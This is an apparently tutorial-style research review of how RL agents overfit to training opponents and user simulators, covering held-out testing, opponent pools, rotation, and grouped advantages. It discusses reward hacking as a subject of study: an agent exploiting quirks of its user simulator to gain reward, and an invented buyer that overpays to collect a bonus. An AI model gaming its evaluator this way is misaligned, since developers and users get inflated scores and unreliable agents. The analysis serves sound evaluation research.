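Developers now train language models to handle customer-service requests by having them talk to a user simulator, another language model that plays the customer. The agent being trained can learn to rely on quirks in the simulator's behaviour, which *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls user-simulator hacking.

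Their test tasks come from τ²-Bench, a benchmark with retail, airline and telecom customers. To succeed, the agent has to leave the company's database in the correct final state, for example with the right order cancelled, regardless of how satisfied the customer sounds. The reward in training was also based on the state of the database.

Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer. They trained it separately at two simulator temperatures, a setting that controls how random the simulator's word choices are. At 0.1 the simulator gives nearly the same reply every time, and at 1.0 its replies vary much more. The researchers then tested the agents at different stages of training, once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and once with GPT-4.1, which had not been used in training.

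The agent with the predictable customer earned more reward in training and earned it sooner. It also kept its high test scores when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its success on the retail tasks peaked at around step 600 to 700 of training and then fell sharply, while its training reward remained high. The agent with the more varied customer earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook those of the other agent. (The paper plots these scores as curves and doesn't state their exact values.)

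Since the database check was sound, the agent with the predictable customer did complete its tasks in training, but its methods worked less well with other customers. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it learned phrases that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The curves are consistent with this but don't identify any such phrases.

A test with the training simulator alone would have missed the problem, and the paper's main result relies on such a test. The best LOGIGEN model completes 79.5 percent of the benchmark's tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also the customer in training, though in the more varied setting. GPT-5's score of 80.0 percent in the same comparison comes from tests with GPT-4.1 as the customer, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The LOGIGEN score also doesn't measure success with unfamiliar customers.

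A drop in an agent's score after a change of simulator is not enough to show overfitting, because some simulated customers are easier to serve than others. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested one fixed agent, based on GPT-5.5, with different customers. It succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with real people and 82.4 to 84.4 percent of the time with each of three leading commercial models. With two small Qwen models, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with people. Since the agent was fixed, these differences reflect how clear and cooperative each customer was. Zeng and colleagues' experiment controls for this, because the agent trained with the more varied customer also faced GPT-4.1 and its scores didn't collapse.

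The results with real people also suggest that several held-out simulators may be unrealistically helpful in the same way, so an agent could pass with all of them and still struggle with the public. Phan and colleagues trained their own simulator on human conversations to behave more like a real customer. Agents trained with it outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulator on all nine simulators that neither group had seen in training.

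*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) varies only the training simulator, keeping the starting model, scoring rubric and judge the same, to isolate the simulator's effect. It then tests each assistant with simulators that weren't used to train that assistant, and finally with human participants. The results resemble a cross-play table, with training simulators as rows and test simulators as columns.

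Such a table needs several training runs per row. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports a small one, in which models trained with either a 20-billion- or a 120-billion-parameter simulator were each tested with both simulators on 34 retail tasks. The better simulator to train with depended on which one played the customer in the test and on when training stopped. But each model had only one training run, and the differences were no larger than the variation between rounds of testing (standard deviations of 2.9 to 9.5 points). The paper rightly doesn't conclude that either simulator is better.

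### New individuals and new kinds

A new opponent from another run of the same training method may still behave much like the opponents the agent trained against. An opponent from a different method, or one written by hand, is more likely to behave differently. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) separately scores intra-algorithm cross-play, which pairs agents from independent runs of one algorithm, and inter-algorithm cross-play, which pairs agents from different algorithms.

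Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, compared both in a game where two players land a spacecraft together. The agent controls the main engine and its partner the side thrusters. The partners came from four families:

- Constrained partners learned to fly with human-like reaction delays and limits on what they could perceive.
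- Population-based training (PBT) produced partners that had learned alongside many others.
- Fictitious co-play (FCP) used self-play agents saved at three levels of skill.
- Ordinary multi-agent learning (MARL) produced partners that had learned together with one teammate.

Simmons and colleagues trained ten agents with each family and tested them with 15 new partners from every family. With one exception among the MARL partners, no agent had met any of its test partners. An agent's score with its own family therefore measures success with new individuals, and its score with the other three measures success with new kinds. The last column below is a rough calculation from their published averages that leaves the constrained partners out of the held-out families:

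| Agent's training partners | New partners, same family | Other three families | Change | Change without constrained partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 | – |
| PBT | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 | about −10 |
| FCP | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 | about −22 |
| MARL | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 | about +5 |

Simmons and colleagues warn against directly comparing how agents' scores change with unfamiliar partners, because every agent scored lowest with the constrained partners. Agents trained with constrained partners appear to improve with strangers, but they started from a low score and could hardly fail to improve. All the other agents appear to get worse, partly because the constrained partners pulled down their held-out average. Without those partners, more than half of the drop disappears for both PBT and FCP agents.

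A fairer comparison scores both agents with partners from the same two families, which neither agent trained with. Agents trained with constrained partners then did about as well as PBT agents (4.5 points lower, with a 95 percent interval from 11.4 lower to 1.9 higher) and FCP agents (4.0 points higher, with an interval from 1.8 lower to 10.0 higher). They beat MARL agents by 27.5 points. The experiment is therefore some evidence that PBT and FCP agents depend on the kind of partner they trained with, but not that training with constrained partners produces better results with strangers than those two methods do.

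Held-out opponents are a sample, just as held-out levels are. The standard deviation of the agents' scores across constrained partners was more than 100 points, compared with 7 to 29 points in the other families. With 15 partners, a standard deviation of 100 gives a standard error of about 26 points in the family's average, however many episodes each partner plays.

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, provide a simpler example with five seen and five unseen opponents. The game is capture-the-flag at sea, with three boats on each side. The players are programs that a language model rewrites over 400 rounds, keeping the versions that score best against the seen opponents. This isn't reinforcement learning, but repeated selection against the same few opponents can cause the same kind of overfitting. Li and colleagues compared their own system, FAMOU, which adds its past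 champions to the opponents, with an existing one called ShinkaEvolve. The same language model wrote the code for both:

| System | Win rate, seen opponents | Win rate, unseen opponents | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% | 17% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% | 56% |

Anyone choosing a system by its results against the seen opponents would have picked ShinkaEvolve, which won only about a third of its games against unseen ones. Tougher unseen opponents may explain part of each system's drop in win rate, but both systems faced the same ten, so that can't explain why one dropped so much more. Li and colleagues say that a third system, OpenEvolve, didn't overfit when it ran with a different language model, because it never learned to play well. But its win rate fell from 45.2 percent against seen opponents to 26.2 percent against unseen ones, a relative drop of 42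 percent, so weak play against familiar opponents doesn't rule out overfitting.

The unseen opponents weren't very different from the seen ones. Nine of the ten opponents were handwritten programs, and some unseen programs used the same techniques as seen ones, such as assigning roles to boats by auction. A new kind of opponent might have caused larger losses.

The number of games per opponent also matters. In preliminary tests, scores from three games per opponent had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games. Li and colleagues used 20 games per opponent for the results above.

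A researcher can check how different the held-out opponents are from one another. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for testing agents with unfamiliar teammates, does this by training a separate agent to play as well as possible with each test teammate, then pairing every agent with every teammate. If the agent trained for teammate A does just as well with teammate B, the two teammates demand similar play, so an agent that trains with A has little new to learn for B. Most teammates in *JaxAHT* needed their own agent, but some groups could share one, particularly teammates trained with the same algorithm. Holding out a whole group like this is a harder test than holding out one of its members.

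### Beating a set of opponents and being hard to exploit

An agent may beat a large set of held-out opponents and still have a weakness that none of them exploits. An agent with no weakness may only break even on average. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses rock wins every round against one that always chooses scissors, but loses every round to one that always chooses paper. A player that chooses each move at random can't be exploited, but it breaks even on average against everyone.

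Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to measure a player's population return and its exploitability. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds, and a player gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. The opponents are 43 programs from competitions held in the early 2000s, some of them deliberately weak. Population return is the player's average score per match against a program drawn at random from the 43. Exploitability is the score that the best possible opponent would achieve against the player. Finding that opponent takes a lot of computation, so Lanctot and colleagues mostly use the highest average score that any of the 43 programs achieves against the player.

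| Player | Population return | Worst average loss to any of the 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, a competition winner | 288 | 4 |
| Agent trained against the 43 and a copy of itself | 258 | 11 |
| PhasenBott, a competition entry | 232 | 112 |
| Chinchilla, a language model | 201 | 46 |
| Random play | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

PhasenBott has the third-highest return in the table, but one of the other programs beats it by 112 points per match. Random play has a true exploitability of zero, and its measured value of 9 comes mostly from taking the largest of 43 noisy averages. These results are from 2023 and don't show how well current language models would play.

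A set of opponents can reveal only the weaknesses that its members exploit. Lanctot and colleagues also trained eight learning agents against each of the 43 programs and recorded the best score among them. This averaged 420 points per match, while the best score by any of the other programs averaged 316. The fixed set therefore missed about a quarter of the points that a specially trained opponent could win, and a stronger learner might have won more.

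They used the same programs to test an agent against held-out opponents. An agent trained against all 43 programs reached a population return of about 220. When it trained against 33 and played the other ten, it averaged 120 to 130. The held-out ten varied across 50 splits, so an unusually tough selection can't explain the drop. The agent scored more than 40 percent lower against unfamiliar programs but still did far better than random play, so some of what it had learned applied to them.

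Lanctot and colleagues got the opposite result with regularised Nash dynamics, a method that aims for play no opponent can exploit. No program beat the resulting agent by more than about 20 to 40 points per match, but its population return was close to zero, about the same as random play. The agent would be a reasonable choice against an expert looking for weaknesses, but a poor one against ordinary players who make mistakes.

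## Building a set of opponents and rotating them in training

If an agent depends on one opponent's habits, the usual remedy is to train it against several. The researcher builds an opponent pool and draws one opponent from it for each episode, so a trick that works on only one of them succeeds only part of the time. In the invented bargaining game, waiting for round three is no longer a good rule once half the sellers become less willing to compromise as the game goes on. Whether the buyer then learns to bargain depends on how different the sellers are and how the training program draws them.

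### Where opponents come from

The simplest opponents are scripts with adjustable settings. A seller for the bargaining game needs only three: how far above its own valuation it opens, how much it lowers the price each round, and the smallest margin it will accept. A high opening and small steps make an aggressive seller, while a low opening and large steps make one that concedes quickly. Scripts run fast, and the researcher knows exactly which opponents the agent has met. But these sellers all lower the price in equal steps whatever the buyer does, so an agent can work out the step from the first two prices and predict the rest. It would learn nothing about a seller that concedes only when the buyer does, because that behaviour needs a different rule, not different settings.

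In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) split their opponents into a training set and a held-out set. The games were rock-paper-scissors and a form of poker, and each opponent was a language model with written instructions to follow a particular strategy. Experienced players wrote the first strategies, language models added more, and people checked the results. The held-out strategies keep the general intention of the training strategies but change what triggers a behaviour or when in the game it appears. Cai and colleagues also ran a tournament among the opponents and gave each an Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess, to check that both sets covered a wide range of difficulty.

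Saved copies of the agent are even easier to obtain than scripts. They provide a range of skill, since early copies play badly and later ones well, but copies from one training run tend to play in similar ways. Fictitious co-play (FCP), which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, therefore saves copies from several independent runs. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program from 2019, used a more elaborate arrangement called a league. Its main agents trained against current and past members of the league, including "exploiters" trained to find the main agents' weaknesses. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) explains that a league is often meant to produce a single strong player that can match or beat every earlier version.

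Researchers can also train a separate population and reward its members for differing from one another. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods from 2023. The first, MEP, gives a bonus for the entropy of the population's average policy. This bonus rewards both disagreement between members and randomness within each member, so a population can increase it by acting more randomly, without any new strategy. The second, CoMeDi, adds members one at a time. Each new member has to score well with a copy of itself and badly with whichever existing member is its best partner. It could meet the second condition by deliberately failing with other partners, so CoMeDi starts some episodes with the two members playing together, then has the new member play both seats and rewards it for its score from that point.

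Finally, a language model can play the opponent from a description of a character, or write a program that does.

### Populations that look varied but play alike

Teiletche and colleagues start from a weakness in how earlier methods measure variety. If two cooks only carry onions but take different routes around the kitchen, a measure based on their movements counts them as different, even though a teammate would need the same skills to work with either.

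They found little real variety in populations from independent self-play runs. In one of their games, two players score by meeting at the same landmark, and all four landmarks are equally good. They trained five populations of four partners each. On average, a population's favourite meeting points covered 2.8 of the four landmarks, and in one population all four partners preferred the landmark in the west. An agent that trains with that population gains little by learning to go anywhere else.

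The collapse did more damage in Overcooked, where two cooks have to fetch onions, load and start a pot, then fetch a dish and serve the soup. About 80 percent of what the self-play partners did was fetch and load onions. Agents that trained with them left the onions to their partners, and loaded none when tested with unfamiliar partners. With a partner that only served soup, neither agent cooked and the team scored zero. FCP didn't help, because its earlier copies of the self-play partners also mostly carried onions, but less skilfully.

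The 20 partners had also hardly learned the game, since serving soup made up 0 percent of their actions after rounding. Longer training might have produced partners that contributed more, and the experiment can't separate the effect of too little training from the effect of too little variety.

PopGen, the method that Teiletche and colleagues propose, begins with words. A language model describes many ways of playing, selects the best of them, and writes a program for each. A model then watches the program play and judges in what fraction of episodes it fits its description, and a stronger model suggests corrections. To measure the variety of K descriptions, the researchers convert each into a vector e of length 1, so that similar texts get similar vectors, and average the distance between every pair:

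D = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ √(2(1 − e_k · e_l)),

where the sum runs over all pairs k < l.

Each method below trained an agent with its own population, then tested it with four scripted partners that no agent had met. These are the Overcooked scores, averaged over five runs:

| Training partners | Average with unseen partners | With the worst partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 63 | 0 |
| FCP | 41 | 0 |
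| MEP | 34 | 2 |
| CoMeDi | 86 | 11 |
| PopGen | 121 | 31 |

PopGen also had the highest average in the other three games. The size of its lead in Overcooked is uncertain, because the standard deviation between runs was 59 for the average and 45 for the worst partner. CoMeDi's agents scored far higher than PopGen's with the two partners that only served soup (141 against 53, and 112 against 53).

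The test also suits PopGen because its training partners, like the Overcooked test partners, are programs that mostly stick to one job. Every other method trained with neural-network partners. Teiletche and colleagues never showed the language models the test behaviours, but a model that lists ways to play Overcooked is quite likely to include a cook who only carries onions. They acknowledge that they tested only with synthetic partners and that a study with people is still needed.

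Varied descriptions don't guarantee varied play. PopGen's programs fitted their descriptions in 66 percent of episodes on average. When a language model instead wrote a reward function for each description and the researchers trained a network on it, the networks fitted their descriptions in 43 percent of episodes on average, and in only 13 percent in a game about collecting food. This is a reason to count what each opponent does, as Teiletche and colleagues did with the landmarks, before relying on the pool.

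The pool may not have to be large. In Overcooked, agents that trained with one or two PopGen behaviours scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average score with the worst partner rose to as much as 39, and the overall average levelled off after four. Overcooked has few jobs to divide, so a more complex game would probably need a larger pool.

### Drawing an opponent without revealing which one it is

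The training program should draw an opponent at the start of each episode without telling the agent which one it drew. An agent that is told can learn a separate routine for each opponent, and those routines may not work against a new one. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) hides this information while training a small language model to play tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. The model plays three games in a row against the same opponent and writes itself notes after each. It has to work out from the play what kind of opponent it faces, which in poker may be conservative, aggressive or something in between.

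Labels can also leak less obviously, through the seller's name or wording. If the stubborn seller is always called Victor, the buyer can learn to respond to the name. Wording is harder to disguise, because a language model instructed to be stubborn will also sound stubborn. One solution is to choose the name, tone and bargaining rule independently, so that the pool includes rude sellers who give way and polite ones who don't. The buyer then has to pay attention to the prices. To check for leaks, the researcher can train a simple classifier to guess the bargaining rule from the seller's name and greeting alone. If it does better than chance, the name or greeting still gives information about the rule.

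Language models that write out their reasoning before they speak can reveal their instructions in that reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer to negotiate with a language-model seller, and their program removes each side's private reasoning before the other side sees the message. Phan and colleagues address a related leak by training their simulated customer to lose reward if it describes its assigned behaviour instead of acting it out.

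Seats and roles need rotating too. If the agent always moves first, it may learn an opening that is useless when it moves second, and its score against an opponent will mix its skill with the advantage of its seat. Random seating, which Patwa (2026) uses in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, removes the bias on average. Cai and colleagues go further in their poker tests. They play every deal twice, with the players swapping both seats and cards, and add the results, so a lucky hand helps each side once. Similarly, the buyer in the bargaining game could make the first offer in half the episodes.

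### Uniform draws and harder opponents

With uniform sampling, the agent is equally likely to face each opponent and learns to maximise its average score across the pool. It can average well while failing completely against one opponent. An agent that scores 30 against nine opponents and zero against the tenth averages 27, and training may do little to improve its play against the tenth if that would lower its scores against the other nine.

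The alternative is to draw difficult opponents more often. PopGen and MEP both rank the K opponents by the agent's recent scores against them, from 1 for the highest score to K for the lowest. The probability of drawing opponent k, with rank r_k, is

p(k) = r_k^β / Σ r_j^β.

If β is 0, sampling is uniform. With four opponents and β = 1, the value that Teiletche and colleagues use, the probabilities from easiest to hardest are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. With β = 2, they are about 3, 13, 30 and 53 percent. Because the formula uses ranks, it works the same whether scores run from 0 to 1 or into the hundreds. But it also treats a tiny difference in scores like a huge one, so if the averages come from only a few episodes, chance can change the order and therefore the probabilities.

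An agent can score low against an opponent even when there is nothing more to learn. A seller that never drops its price leaves the buyer little to win however well it plays, yet with β = 1 and four sellers it would take up 40 percent of the training. A fairer measure is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score against each opponent. The researcher can estimate that gap by training a specialist against each opponent, which takes a lot of compute, or can reduce the wasted training by drawing a fixed share of opponents uniformly. The published comparisons don't include a PopGen agent with uniform draws, so they don't show whether hardest-first sampling is responsible for PopGen's results.

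### Comparing attempts against the same opponent

Much current training of language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get that attempt's advantage. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

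This comparison goes wrong if the attempts in a group face different opponents. Suppose a buyer bargains twice with a soft seller and twice with a tough one:

| Seller | Buyer's profit | Advantage in one mixed group | Advantage in separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 32 | +12 | +2 |
| Soft | 28 | +8 | −2 |
| Tough | 12 | −8 | +2 |
| Tough | 8 | −12 | −2 |

In the mixed group, the training program reinforces the weaker attempt against the soft seller and discourages the better attempt against the tough one. This partly cancels out over many groups, because good and bad attempts are equally likely to face the soft seller, but it still adds a lot of noise. Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which makes the problem worse. In this example, the difference between the two attempts against the same seller shrinks from 2 to 0.4.

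Yang and colleagues measured the effect in tic-tac-toe, using an algorithm related to GRPO. The trained model succeeded 67.2 percent of the time when all attempts in a group faced the same type of opponent, and 54.7 percent when the types were mixed within groups. All their scores are multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 test runs. If so, the difference is about two standard errors, before allowing for variation between training runs. This is moderate evidence for the effect, which was already expected from the arithmetic.

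The same reasoning applies to any other source of luck. Cai and colleagues give every poker attempt in a group the same cards and the same opponent strategy. They reward the notes their model writes after a game based only on the result of the next game, because later games would add the luck of more deals. Liu and colleagues give all eight attempts in a group the same product and the same type of seller. Some luck remains because the seller still chooses its words partly at random.

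This pseudocode puts the pieces together for a buyer that trains against a pool of sellers:

```
function choose_opponent(pool, beta):
    if some opponent has fewer than 50 recent scores:
        return a random one of those
    with probability 0.2:
        return a uniform draw from pool      # keeps easy opponents in use
    sort pool from highest to lowest average recent score
    give the opponent in place k the weight k^beta
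    return a draw in proportion to the weights

repeat until the budget runs out:
    batch = empty
    for g in 1 to 32:
        opponent = choose_opponent(pool, beta = 1)
        settings = opponent.draw_settings()  # such as the size of its price steps
        disguise = random name and tone      # independent of the opponent
        level    = random choice from the training levels
        for first_mover in [buyer, seller]:
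            # every attempt in this group faces the same situation
            rewards = play 8 episodes with opponent, settings, disguise,
                      level and first_mover
            advantages = rewards − average(rewards)
            add the episodes and advantages to batch
            add rewards to opponent's recent scores
    update the agent from batch
    discard recent scores that are more than 20 updates old
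```

Setting `beta` to 0 gives uniform sampling. The two seats form separate groups because moving first may itself be an advantage. Each update draws from the pool 32 times so that the agent doesn't adapt to one opponent at a time and forget the others. `pool` contains no held-out opponents.

### Evidence for and against rotation

Yang and colleagues also compared their mixed pool with a single fixed opponent. For tic-tac-toe, the pool contained random players, players with a favourite pattern, and players that used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method that simulates many continuations before each move. An agent trained against one fixed opponent did slightly better against a search player that ran 100 simulations per move. Against an unfamiliar search player that ran 1,000, where a draw is about the best possible result, the agent trained on the mixed pool needed fewer games to reach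 a perfect record. One would expect this trade-off from rotation, but the test was small in scale, because the unfamiliar opponent was a stronger version of a familiar kind and tic-tac-toe is a very simple game.

The mix of opponents also mattered. A pool split evenly between search players and simpler ones led to 67.2 percent success, compared with 57.8 percent for a pool with more of the players that had favourite patterns.

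Patwa's experiments with Big 2 point the other way. Big 2 is a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards. Patwa trained agents against current copies of themselves, against saved earlier copies, or against a fairly strong scripted player called Smart. Each agent then played 1,000 games against three Smart players, so an equally good player would win about 25 percent. The table shows win rates for PPO and for a method that learns to estimate the value of each action:

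| Training opponents | PPO | Value estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of itself | 43.5% | 32.5% |
| Saved earlier copies | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| Smart only | 37.8% | 29.9% |

Training against Smart alone therefore prepared the agent less well for playing Smart than self-play did, even though the self-play agent never met Smart in training. Patwa suggests that a scripted player keeps steering the game into the same few kinds of situation, and that practice against saved copies is wasted on mistakes the agent can already punish. Current copies improve along with the agent, so they remain a suitable challenge. In effect, self-play also provides some rotation, because the opponent changes slightly with each update.

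A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the self-play agent had roughly four times as many decisions to learn from in the same number of games. In self-play, the agent learns from the decisions in all four seats, while against Smart it controls and learns from only one. The comparison with saved copies may have the same problem. Each result also comes from one training run, and the 2.9-point gap between current and saved copies for PPO is only about 1.3 standard errors, even counting only the uncertainty from the test games. Patwa expects that saved copies might improve robustness more in longer training.

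In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a language model in six simple games. They trained it against itself, a random player or search players of various strengths, and self-play raised its later win rate the most. They attribute this to self-play being evenly matched. The untrained model won only 5 percent of its games against the strongest search player, so those games contained few good moves to learn from. Duplicating examples to even out the numbers didn't help. The comparison shows that self-play can work better than training against a badly matched opponent. It doesn't show how self-play compares with training against a varied pool, because each agent trained against only one kind of opponent.

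LeRoy and Kolb compared rotation with plain training in a game where two observers spot moving targets and two drones chase them. With rotation, each of the four players had three policies that learned by different algorithms, and every episode drew one policy per player. With plain training, each player had one PPO policy and always learned alongside the same three teammates. The researchers then replaced one member of each kind of team with an unfamiliar policy. Agents trained with rotation averaged 174.5, compared with 129.4 for the others.

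LeRoy and Kolb conclude that plain training generalises about as well, because the standard deviations (180 and 154) are large and overlap. But those figures measure how much scores vary between episodes, not how uncertain the averages are. With about 106 independent test episodes per method, a difference of 45 points would be statistically significant for these particular networks. Their view is better supported by the plain agents' scores, which were about the same with the stranger (129.4) as with their usual teammates (125.1). The plain agents hadn't come to depend on those teammates, so rotation had no dependence to fix. The stranger may also have been easy to work with, because it used a variant of an algorithm in the rotation pool and three of the four team members were still familiar.

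These results are reasonably consistent if the value of rotation depends on the game. Overcooked and the landmark game have several equally good ways to cooperate, and an agent that knows only one of them fails with a partner that uses another. In Big 2, the cards change every time, and play that works against one opponent mostly works against others. Self-play can still go wrong in a competitive game. In Territory Paint Wars, an agent kept winning half its games against its training partner even as it began losing to a random player. A sensible approach is to start with self-play or a single opponent, run the held-out tests, and build a pool if the agent fails them.

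### Sellers and customers played by language models

The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained had only one kind of seller, a Qwen model with neutral instructions. They later tested it against the same model with instructions to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer, and against a GPT-5.4 seller. GPT-5.4 was new to the buyer. The hostile instructions appear only in the description of the robustness tests, which implies that they were new too. A reward of 1 means that the buyer captured the whole gap between its budget and the seller's cost:

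| Seller | Trained buyer | Same model before training | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, as in training | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Begging | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.18 |

The trained buyer lost 85 percent of its reward against the unyielding seller. GPT-5.4, which had never trained against the neutral seller, lost all of its reward, so most of the trained buyer's drop probably reflects a harder opponent. The trained buyer also lost a smaller share than GPT-5.4 did against the insulting seller and the GPT-5.4 seller. So a buyer can learn a lot from one seller, though training on 802 different products may have partly made up for the lack of variety in sellers. The experiment doesn't include a buyer trained with rotating sellers, which might have done better still. The begging and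 insulting instructions are also mild tests of bargaining, because they mainly affect how the seller talks.

Asking a language model for a list of different characters often produces less variety than the list suggests. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones on 19 features, such as message length and how often they push back, and scored how well a set of simulated users covered the range of real behaviour. For customers of a shop and an airline, the default simulator scored 0.15 and ten personas from a single prompt scored 0.34, compared with 0.62 for samples of real people. On programming tasks, the ten personas scored 0.35, lower than the default simulator's 0.57.

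Chopra and colleagues improved on this by evolving the program that writes the personas. In each round, a language model edits the program, and the edited version produces a set of simulated users who talk to a fixed agent. The score rewards both resemblance to real users and coverage of their range, because ten copies of one convincing person would score well on resemblance alone. The best programs replaced vague traits such as "ambiguous" with specific instructions, such as to leave the order number out of the first message or to answer one question at a time. Coverage for the shop and airline customers rose to 0.66.

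They then trained two agents on equal amounts of conversation, one with the default customer only and the other with a mixture of default and evolved customers. The training was supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations, so the results are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. With four difficult simulated customers that neither agent had trained on, the agent trained on the mixture did 17 percent better in the shop tasks and 8 percent better in the shop and airline tasks combined. In 239 live chats with people, it completed 36.4 percent of tasks, compared with 29.5 percent for the other agent. Its rate of actions that the customer didn't want was also lower, at 10.2 percent compared with 18.6 percent. If the chats were split evenly between the agents, the difference in completed tasks is little more than one standard error, and the difference in unwanted actions is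 nearly two.

Phan and colleagues used reinforcement learning and put the variety inside a single simulator. The simulator was trained on human conversations and on 13 awkward behaviours found in real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through or not answering a request for clarification. Across the nine unfamiliar simulators, agents trained with it scored 29.5 on average, against 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. The advantage ranged from 1.5 to 4.6 points, though all nine tests used the same trained agents. The new simulator was also more realistic than GPT-5.5 in several ways, so the gain can't be credited to variety alone.

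### What rotation costs

LeRoy and Kolb's rotated agents needed 9 million training steps, compared with 3 million for the plain ones, because each player had three policies to train. A ready-made pool avoids this extra training. PopGen's partners are finished programs that take almost no time to run, and most of the work is in writing and testing them. Language-model opponents need more computation during training because every reply requires another call to a model. Liu and colleagues ran 512 negotiations for each update of their buyer.

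Learning can also be slower, because the agent gets less practice against each opponent and its reward depends on which opponent it draws. For example, the LOGIGEN agent trained with the more varied customer looked worse in training but did better in the end with an unfamiliar customer. A researcher who stops training early, or who chooses between methods by training reward, would pick the wrong agent.

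More training doesn't remove the last drawback. Suppose an item is worth 80 to the buyer. One kind of seller offers it at 50 in round one and at 70 afterwards, while another asks 65 at first and drops to 50 in round three. Sellers' valuations vary between episodes, so the first price doesn't reveal which kind the buyer has met. A buyer that always accepts in round one earns 30 from the first kind and 15 from the second, an average of 22.5. A buyer that always waits for round three earns 10 and 30, an average of 20. An agent trained against only one kind of seller would earn 30 from it. Rotation steers the agent towards the best compromise, which is to accept in round one and earn 15 less than the specialist from the second kind of seller.

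An agent can recover some of that profit if it has time to work out which opponent it is facing. Yang and colleagues train for this by rewarding the improvement from each game to the next. Apart from discounting, these rewards add up to the score in the last game, so the agent is free to experiment in the earlier ones. Against the stronger search player in tic-tac-toe, the trained agent drew 81 percent of its first games and all of its last games. The method is much less useful to an agent that meets each opponent only once.

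## Testing new seeds and new opponents together

A test on held-out seeds usually keeps the opponents the same, and a test with held-out opponents usually keeps the levels the same. An agent in real use will often meet a stranger on a level it has never seen, and passing both tests separately doesn't guarantee that it will cope. The researcher can find out by crossing the two tests, which gives four cells:

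| | Familiar opponents | Held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | Both familiar | New opponents only |
| Held-out levels | New seeds only | Both new |

The same finished network should play in all four cells and choose its actions by the same rule. The two cells in each column should use the same opponents. A random policy should also play in every cell, because the score a policy can get without skill depends on the opponent. For example, a generous seller leaves even a random buyer with some profit.

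Trained held-out opponents need an extra check, because they may play badly on new levels if they practised only on the training levels. That would raise the agent's score in a competitive game and lower it in a cooperative one. Scripted opponents mostly avoid this problem, as do opponents trained on a wide range of levels.

### The four buyers in four cells

The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1. A random buyer would score 0.30 in every cell. The drop from the first column is in brackets.

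| Buyer | Both familiar | New seeds only | New sellers only | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | 0.90 | 0.35 (0.55) | 0.40 (0.50) | 0.30 (0.60) |
| Clock-watcher | 0.90 | 0.88 (0.02) | 0.40 (0.50) | 0.38 (0.52) |
| Bargainer | 0.90 | 0.87 (0.03) | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.78 (0.12) |
| Signer | 0.90 | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.90 (0.00) |

The memoriser and the clock-watcher both fall to 0.40 with new sellers, so that test alone can't distinguish them. Testing with new seeds can, because the memoriser drops by 0.55 and the clock-watcher by only 0.02. When the seeds and sellers are both new, the memoriser does no better than a random buyer.

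The bargainer does slightly worse with new sellers, perhaps because they are tougher. The signer, which overpays to collect its bonus, does just as well as before. Both gaps are small, and a real bargainer could also have no gap if the new sellers were as easy as the old one, so the researcher still has to check the contract prices to see which buyer has learned to bargain.

If the two changes did independent damage, the score with both new would be

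new seeds only + new sellers only − both familiar.

This gives 0.38 for the clock-watcher, which is exactly right, and 0.77 for the bargainer, which is nearly right. It gives −0.15 for the memoriser, which scores higher than that because either change alone already takes it close to the floor, so adding the other can lower its score only slightly.

The combined score can also be much worse than the formula predicts when an agent has two habits and each works where the other fails. Suppose a fifth buyer has memorised the seller's valuation on every training level, which helps against any seller that opens at the usual price. On levels it doesn't recognise, it waits for round three. It might score 0.90 with both familiar, 0.88 with only the seeds new and 0.80 with only the sellers new, so it would pass both separate tests. The formula predicts 0.78 with both new, but neither habit works there,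 and the buyer might score only 0.38.

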